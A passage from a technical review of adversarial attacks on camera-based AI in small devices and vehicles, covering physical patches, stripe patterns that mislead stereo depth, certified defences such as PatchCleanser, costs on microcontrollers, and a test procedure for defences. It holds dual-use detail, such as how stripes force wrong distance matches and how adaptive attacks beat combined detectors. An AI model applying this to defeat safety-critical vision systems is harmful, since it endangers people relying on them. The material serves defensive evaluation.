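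The cars in the road tests drove at 5 mph, which keeps a sign in view for about 13 seconds over the last 30 metres, compared with about 2 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it hides the sign for the whole approach 25% of the time at 5 mph and 81% of the time at 30 mph. The tests may therefore understate the danger from attacks that hide signs at normal speeds.

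They did not include fake signs on the cars. By the second formula, SIB's version of that attack would succeed 87.6% of the time on a known model and 64.2% when transferred.

The results for cars may not hold for small devices. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) put natural-looking patches in front of a small test vehicle's camera. The patches lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign across the distances, sizes and positions tested. Lower confidence does not always mean a missed sign. The researchers also generated the patches on a detector trained for that vehicle, an advantage that Wang and colleagues' attacks lacked.

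### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Many drones and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures the horizontal shift d between them. The distance is

Z = F · B / d

where F is the focal length in pixels and B the gap between the cameras. With F = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If the object carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour. A shift of 40 pixels puts the object at 7.5 metres, and a shift of 20 puts it at 15.

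Researchers in Florida and Japan found that simple visual patterns can make several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models misjudge distance, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a self-driving system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger braking. A small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place, and an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement gives no success rates.

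*DepthVanish* (2025) used striped patches to mislead a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera. It also found that plain repeated textures, which work in digital tests, do poorly as physical patches unless regular gaps separate them. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a texture that blends it into the background, causing a driving system to miss obstacles.

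The Florida team's remedies target the matching step. For conventional algorithms, the team changed the software to detect repeated patterns and prevent wrong matches. For AI models, the team altered the model. Training against small pixel changes would address a different problem, since the stripes make two matches equally plausible even in a method with no neural network.

### Cleaning the image

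A 2 × 2 median filter removes isolated pixels but not a 14 × 14 patch, because inside the patch the filter's window covers only patch pixels. Preprocessing defences for patches therefore look for the suspicious region first. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several of these defences on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. A well-known printed-patch attack cut the model's accuracy from about 79% to 3%. Localised gradient smoothing, which dampens areas with unusually sharp brightness changes, brought it back to 53.9%, and the paper's own defence brought it back to 68.7%.

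PatchBlock divides the image into overlapping windows, 50 pixels wide in the best setting, and measures how strongly each window's pixel values depend on those of its neighbours. Adversarial patches tend to give abnormally high values. An outlier detector picks the most unusual 1% of windows, and PatchBlock replaces each with a simplified version that keeps 85–90% of its information.

The defence takes 0.32 seconds per 224 × 224 image on a Jetson Orin Nano, compared with 0.07 seconds for the ResNet-50. Chattopadhyay and colleagues run the defence on the main processor while the graphics processor classifies earlier images, and process images in batches to keep both in use. That can raise the frame rate, but each image still takes at least 0.39 seconds from start to finish. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover about 4 metres in that time. For person detection on larger images,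 the defence alone takes 1.4 seconds.

The person-detection results look impressive, with the detector recovering from 14.28% to 92.86% on one dataset. However, those percentages match 2 and 13 images out of 14, so the test may have used as few as 14 images. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence but reports only standard patch attacks. An adaptive attacker would try to give the patch ordinary statistics, and D'Urso and colleagues' natural-looking patches may already do this to some extent.

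### Training the model

None of the gradient-penalty experiments described earlier included patches, so they are not evidence for or against using gradient penalties to defend against patches. Adversarial training can include patches if the developer generates them during training. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors.

Small networks can be trained with a guarantee against patches through interval bound propagation. This method tracks the highest and lowest value that each unit could take if an attacker controlled the patch, and trains the network to give the right label even in the worst case. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the method reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The guarantee adds no computation at inference, but the clean accuracy is far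 below the 85% that MLPerf Tiny requires.

### Masking and PatchCleanser

Xiang and colleagues' own defence needs no special training and works with any image classifier. It covers part of the image, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the cover in other places:

1. The device chooses a set of masks such that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 14 × 14 patch on a 96 × 96 image, 36 masks of 27 × 27 pixels are enough.
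2. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
3. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer, leaves it in place, and adds each of the 36 masks as a second cover. If all 36 new answers agree with the minority answer, the device returns it.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose a patch on a jacket makes a detector output "no person". Most masks leave some of the patch visible, and the output is still "no person", but one mask covers the patch completely and the output becomes "person". Adding the second masks should not change this output because the patch is already covered, so the device returns "person".

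The guarantee applies to any clean image that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. At least one of the first-round masks hides the patch, so the 36 answers cannot all be the same wrong label. A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. A correct minority answer does pass, and if no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer, which is then correct. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, and whatever the patch contains.

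On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, the best version of PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that the guarantee covers, but a device in use has no correct labels, so it cannot check whether the guarantee covers a particular frame. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, still ranked it as the best certified defence for single labels.

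### The cost of 36 inferences

A clean image takes 36 classifications if every masked copy gets the same label, plus up to 36 more for each copy whose label differs from the majority. With two classes, as many as 18 copies can differ, which brings the total to 684. On the boards in the *Edge Impulse* paper, even 36 runs of the person detector would take 24 to 79 seconds. The NXP and MAX78000 accelerators could run a small CIFAR-10 classifier 36 times in about a second.

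Fewer masks save time but have to be larger. With four, each would cover a third of the 96 × 96 image. Xiang and colleagues tried between 4 and 36 masks on ImageNet. Certified accuracy was 44.3% at the fastest setting, which took 79 milliseconds, and 62.2% at the slowest, which took 672 milliseconds. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the masks to the output of an inner layer, so the layers before it need to run only once.

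Other certified defences use a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. These defences run the network once per image. The table compares Xiang and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 when the patch covers 2.4% of the image.

| Defence | Runs per clean image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 1 | 47.8 | 30.8 |
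| PatchGuard | 1 | 83.9 | 47.3 |
| BagCert | 1 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 36 or more | 97.8 | 78.8 |

BagCert seems the most promising of these for a small device, because it keeps clean accuracy above the MLPerf Tiny target without running the model repeatedly. PatchCleanser's lead comes partly from using a much larger classifier on images enlarged to 224 × 224. A microcontroller-sized model would probably make more mistakes when part of the image is covered, which would lower its certified accuracy.

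All these guarantees assume limits on the patch's size and shape. When Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 2% of an ImageNet image to 8%, certified accuracy fell from about 62% to 46.1%, and with a 25% patch it was 20.5%. Someone who walks up to a doorbell with a printed board can easily exceed the size the developer planned for. Allowing any rectangle instead of only a square, with the area fixed at 1% of the image, reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 images.

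The guarantee does not apply to patterns that cover the whole scene. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues simulated such an attack on a person detector. The attack reduced the share of people detected by 43 percentage points with no defence and by 35 with ObjectSeeker, a leading defence against patches.

The broadest comparison of defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), also omits printed attacks. It tests 11 defences but leaves patterns on clothes and cars to future work.

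### Alarms, repeated frames and second sensors

Monitoring is easier than what PatchCleanser does because a monitor does not have to recover the correct label. Minority Reports, an earlier defence, also compares answers under different masks, but when it detects a patch it only raises an alarm. With a 2% patch on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that it could guarantee a correct answer or an alarm on up to 74.3% of images. At the same clean accuracy as PatchCleanser, about 84%, its guarantee covered close to 60% of images, as PatchCleanser's did. An attacker can set off the alarm at will, so the device still needs a safe fallback. AdvScan's tests did not include patches, so its low error rates do not carry over to them.

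Combining frames takes almost no extra computation, but the rule for combining them determines which attacks become harder. The table compares a car-style memory, which keeps any detection, with a majority vote over five segments. It assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently in each segment.

| Success in one segment | Memory: object hidden | Memory: fake object accepted | Majority vote: either attack |
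|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% | 94% |

A burglar alarm should probably accept a detection from any segment, since missing a person is worse than a false alarm. A lock that opens when it recognises someone should require the segments to agree, because a false detection is the greater danger there. Neither rule helps much against a patch that works from every angle, because it succeeds in all the segments.

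A second sensor does not always help, because one object can sometimes fool both. Gupta and Passerone describe patches that hid pedestrians from visible-light and infrared detectors at once, and an attack on laser scanners that also defeated systems combining laser and camera data. Those infrared detectors were neural networks that detected people by their shape. A simple body-heat motion detector has no neural network to fool, although someone could still block its view.

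## Combining and testing defences on a real device

Most of the studies above tested one defence at a time, often on a desktop computer. In a product, the model and its defences share the same processor, memory and battery, and an attacker can look for an input that gets past all the defences at once.

### The budget for one frame

At 30 frames a second, a device has 33.3 milliseconds to process each frame. This example assumes the model takes 12 of them. Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025), in *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, measured a classifier of about this speed, FD-MobileNet, on a microcontroller with an Ethos-U55 accelerator. Each inference took 10.7 milliseconds and used 0.50 mJ on top of the board's idle power, and the intermediate results needed 1.0 MB of RAM. Without the accelerator, the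 same model took 73.9 milliseconds, so it would have missed the deadline even without a defence.

The table gives the energy and memory use of the hypothetical model FD-MobileNet, assuming colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which take up 150 KB each. Only the 4-bit row includes filtering, assuming four clock cycles per pixel value at 400 MHz.

| Defence | Model runs | Time (ms) | Peak RAM (MB) | Energy above idle (mJ) |
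|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient penalty or adversarial training | 1 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4-bit colour filter | 1 | 13.5 | 1.0 | just over 0.5 |
| Detector with one filtered copy | 2 | 24 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Detector with two filtered copies | 3 | 36 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| PatchCleanser with 36 masks | 36 or more | 432 or more | 1.2 | 18 or more |

The detector with two copies misses the deadline by 2.7 milliseconds. With only a 4-bit copy, it would take 25.5 milliseconds and meet the deadline, and the developer could add adversarial training without increasing inference time. A power-trace check like AdvScan's, which reportedly takes 1.65 milliseconds, would also fit.

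Another way to save time is to run the second and third inferences only when the first looks doubtful. This works on ordinary frames, but an attacker can make every frame look doubtful, and the device will then miss its deadlines unless the time budget covers all three inferences on every frame. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a related attack on phone processors, which raised battery consumption by 14–21% without lowering the model's accuracy.

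Memory use grows much less than running time, because successive runs reuse the same 1.0 MB and the device only needs to store the original image in addition. Two parallel runs would need about 2 MB, which rules out three of the four chips in the earlier table.

Running inference three times per frame triples the energy used above idle, but total energy rises by a smaller factor. If the camera and board draw 50 mW at idle, they use 1.67 mJ per frame. One inference brings the total to 2.17 mJ, and a second brings it to 2.67 mJ, an increase of 23%.

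Counting how many times the model runs gives only a first estimate of a defence's time and energy use. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2022), in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, found that optimised code made a small speech model about ten times faster and cut its energy use by the same factor. Adding a full operating system then left the speed almost unchanged but raised energy use by 65%, because it switched on parts of the chip that the model did not use.

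Loading an image into memory can also take longer than classifying it. In *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML*, Bartoli, Veronesi and colleagues (2025) timed the MLPerf Tiny person-detection model on an STM32N6, a microcontroller with a fast accelerator. Loading the image into internal memory took 1.99 milliseconds and 0.27 mJ, while running the model took 0.61 milliseconds and 0.14 mJ. Even if the chip ran every stage three times, it would need only 8.8 milliseconds per frame, so the detector that misses the deadline with a 12-millisecond model would easily meet it on this chip.

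Le, Le and Vo (2026) report in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* that when the accelerator is a separate part plugged into a small computer, the main processor's work on each image often limits the speed. A filter adds to that work. A very small detection network may run better on the main processor. In Fanariotis and colleagues' tests, a tiny digit classifier took 3.2 milliseconds on the main processor and 5.2 milliseconds on the accelerator, which was busy only 5% of the time.

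### Which defences count as feasible

Published judgements of what a small device can run contain little about adversarial perturbations. Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers for their review, or 61 in total, although the introduction gives 71. They matched none of the defence papers to adversarial attacks, and the review contains no tests of defences against them. Most of the defence papers are about protecting the model from theft. Many describe running part of the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that other software cannot read.

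The closest thing to a verdict comes from a 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues, as summarised in the review. It judged adversarial training and secure boot light enough for microcontrollers, but TLS too demanding. The judgement on adversarial training considers only computing demands, however, and both of Costa and Pinto's MLPerf Tiny models fell below the benchmark's minimum accuracy after such training.

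The review's search also required one of five phrases, such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. It would have missed a study that used only "microcontroller" or "embedded", so the empty category is weak evidence that nobody has tested these defences.

Protecting a model against theft helps indirectly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called REOM that converted 92.6% of 244 models from real phone apps back into a form that lets an attacker compute gradients. PGD then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without access to the model. Keeping the weights secret would block this attack, but an attacker could still train a surrogate on the device's outputs and attack through that.

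### When defences fail together

Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and flag 1% of clean frames, and that their mistakes are independent. If the system raises an alarm when either detector flags a frame, it catches 96% of attacks, but at 30 frames a second it also raises about 51,600 false alarms a day. If it raises an alarm only when both flag the same frame, false alarms fall to about 260 a day and detection falls to 64%.

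An attacker who knows both detectors can search for inputs that both accept, so the 96% becomes much less meaningful. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of attack on three combined defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. The first was a version of the feature-squeezing detector that used colour reduction and a median filter. The second combined a general classifier with "specialists", each trained on a subset of the classes. The third combined three detectors, by Gong, Metzen, Feinman and their respective colleagues, and flagged an image if any of the three did.

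He et al. defeated all three defences with a version of C&W that took each whole defence into account, attacking up to 100 images per test. The table shows the average L2 change the attack needed.

| Combined defence | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists, MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
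| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The combinations made the attacker work only slightly harder. A change of 0.18 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is less than one 8-bit step per value. The combination in the second row seems easier to beat than one of its parts, which makes little sense, since an image that gets past the combined detector normally has to survive colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

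The three detectors failed together partly because they respond to similar things. Examples that He et al. built to fool only Gong's detector also fooled Feinman's 96% of the time and Metzen's 43% of the time. Examples built for Feinman's detector fooled the other two only about 20% of the time, so the detectors were partly independent. The joint attack still fooled all three by treating the highest of their scores as the output of a single detector.

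Networks at different precisions have the same weakness. EMPIR takes a majority vote among a full-precision network and two with 2-bit activations, much like Bernhard and colleagues' system. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average with 100 steps of PGD. EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

Adding a defence can make a model less robust, as thermometer encoding did. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured about 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 32% with an attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. The same network reaches over 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone. They suspect that the preprocessing weakened the attack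 used in training, the same cause as for thermometer encoding.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues for combining many weak defences. It trains a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and lets them vote, on the view that a large and varied set of transformations can cover every attack, while two or three cannot. The method is poorly suited to small devices because each classifier needs its own weights and takes time to run. The camera in the example has time for only two classifiers per frame.

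Defences complement each other better when they target different attackers. Adversarial training forces an attacker with a copy of the model to make larger changes to the input. A query monitor on a gateway slows down an attacker who can see only the device's outputs, and a body-heat sensor can detect a person whom a printed patch hides from the camera. None of these defences makes the others stronger, and an attacker will choose the least protected route, but each protects a route that the others leave open. Of the edge systems described earlier, Gu and colleagues' comes closest to a test of a combined defence, and adaptive attacks got past the filters in front of its small model.

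### A test procedure

The steps below apply to a complete device, including its filter, model and monitor. Most of the reasons for them come from Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on thirteen published defences.

1. State the attacker. Write down whether they have the model file, the scores or only the labels, how many queries they can make and how far they can change the image. Tramèr and colleagues held each defence to the limits its own developers had set, so nobody could dismiss a successful attack as unfair.

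2. Attack the full chain, and count an attack as successful if the device takes the wrong action and raises no alarm. The developers of Mixup Inference, which averages a model's answers over up to 15 blended copies of an image, measured about 57% robust accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same model without the defence. In the example budget, those 15 runs would have taken 180 milliseconds. The attack on a monitor also needs the right goal. One adaptive attack tried to satisfy every class's detector, although only the detector for the predicted class mattered. With that corrected, robust accuracy dropped from 30% to 11% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

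3. Test the exact integer model on the chip, by sending saved 8-bit images through the product's own firmware. A desktop simulation may round differently or include an operation that the chip lacks. It may also hide a model that doesn't fit. Zales, Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model*, loaded 16 motion-tracking models, chosen for their low operation counts, onto a small board, and only 9 fitted. The transfer needs planning, because a 150 KB image takes 13 seconds over a common 115,200-baud serial link, so 1,000 images take 3.6 hours.

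4. Include attacks from a float copy and from a surrogate. Int-8 rounding can block a direct attack while transferred examples still work, so for each image the tester should keep the worst result from any route. The float copy represents an attacker who has recovered the model file, and the surrogate represents one who has only bought the product.

5. Give each attack more effort until the result stops changing. One ensemble had a reported accuracy of 48% at a budget of 0.01, measured with ten attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and got 26%. With 250 steps they got 10%, and with three restarts 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, took it to zero. Running BIM and PGD side by side would not have helped, because they are nearly the same attack.

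6. Raise the budget until accuracy collapses. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all images identical, so a ten-class model should be right about 10% of the time at most. The developers of another ensemble measured nearly 40% at that budget and took the downward trend as evidence against gradient masking. The cause was unstable arithmetic in the last layers. Once Tramèr and colleagues had removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy at 0.031 was under 5%, not the reported 57%. The tester should switch the monitor off for this step, since a monitor can quite properly reject a grey image.

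7. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy, false alarms, latency, peak memory and energy from the same firmware. A monitor can catch every attack by flagging every frame, and a filter can look free if nobody times it. MLPerf Tiny measures accuracy and energy in separate set-ups, as Bartoli and colleagues point out, whereas their own method records accuracy, time and energy in one run. The latency figure should include the slowest frame under attack.

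Energy measurements also have to use the schedule the product will run on. Zales and colleagues ran one model continuously on an STM32N657 and measured 8.0 mJ per inference at 800 MHz and 17.1 mJ at 300 MHz. When the board had to wait for its next input, the energy used during the extra waiting time at the faster clock cancelled 97% of that saving. When the chip was in deep sleep between inputs, the slower clock used slightly less energy overall.

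In *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems*, Almeida, Beserra and colleagues (2026) found little standardisation in how researchers measure and report energy on small devices. The figures in this section reflect this, as Fanariotis and colleagues subtracted idle power, Bartoli and colleagues measured only the chip's core, and Zales and colleagues measured the whole board. Testers should therefore report where they connected the meter and whether the result includes idle power.
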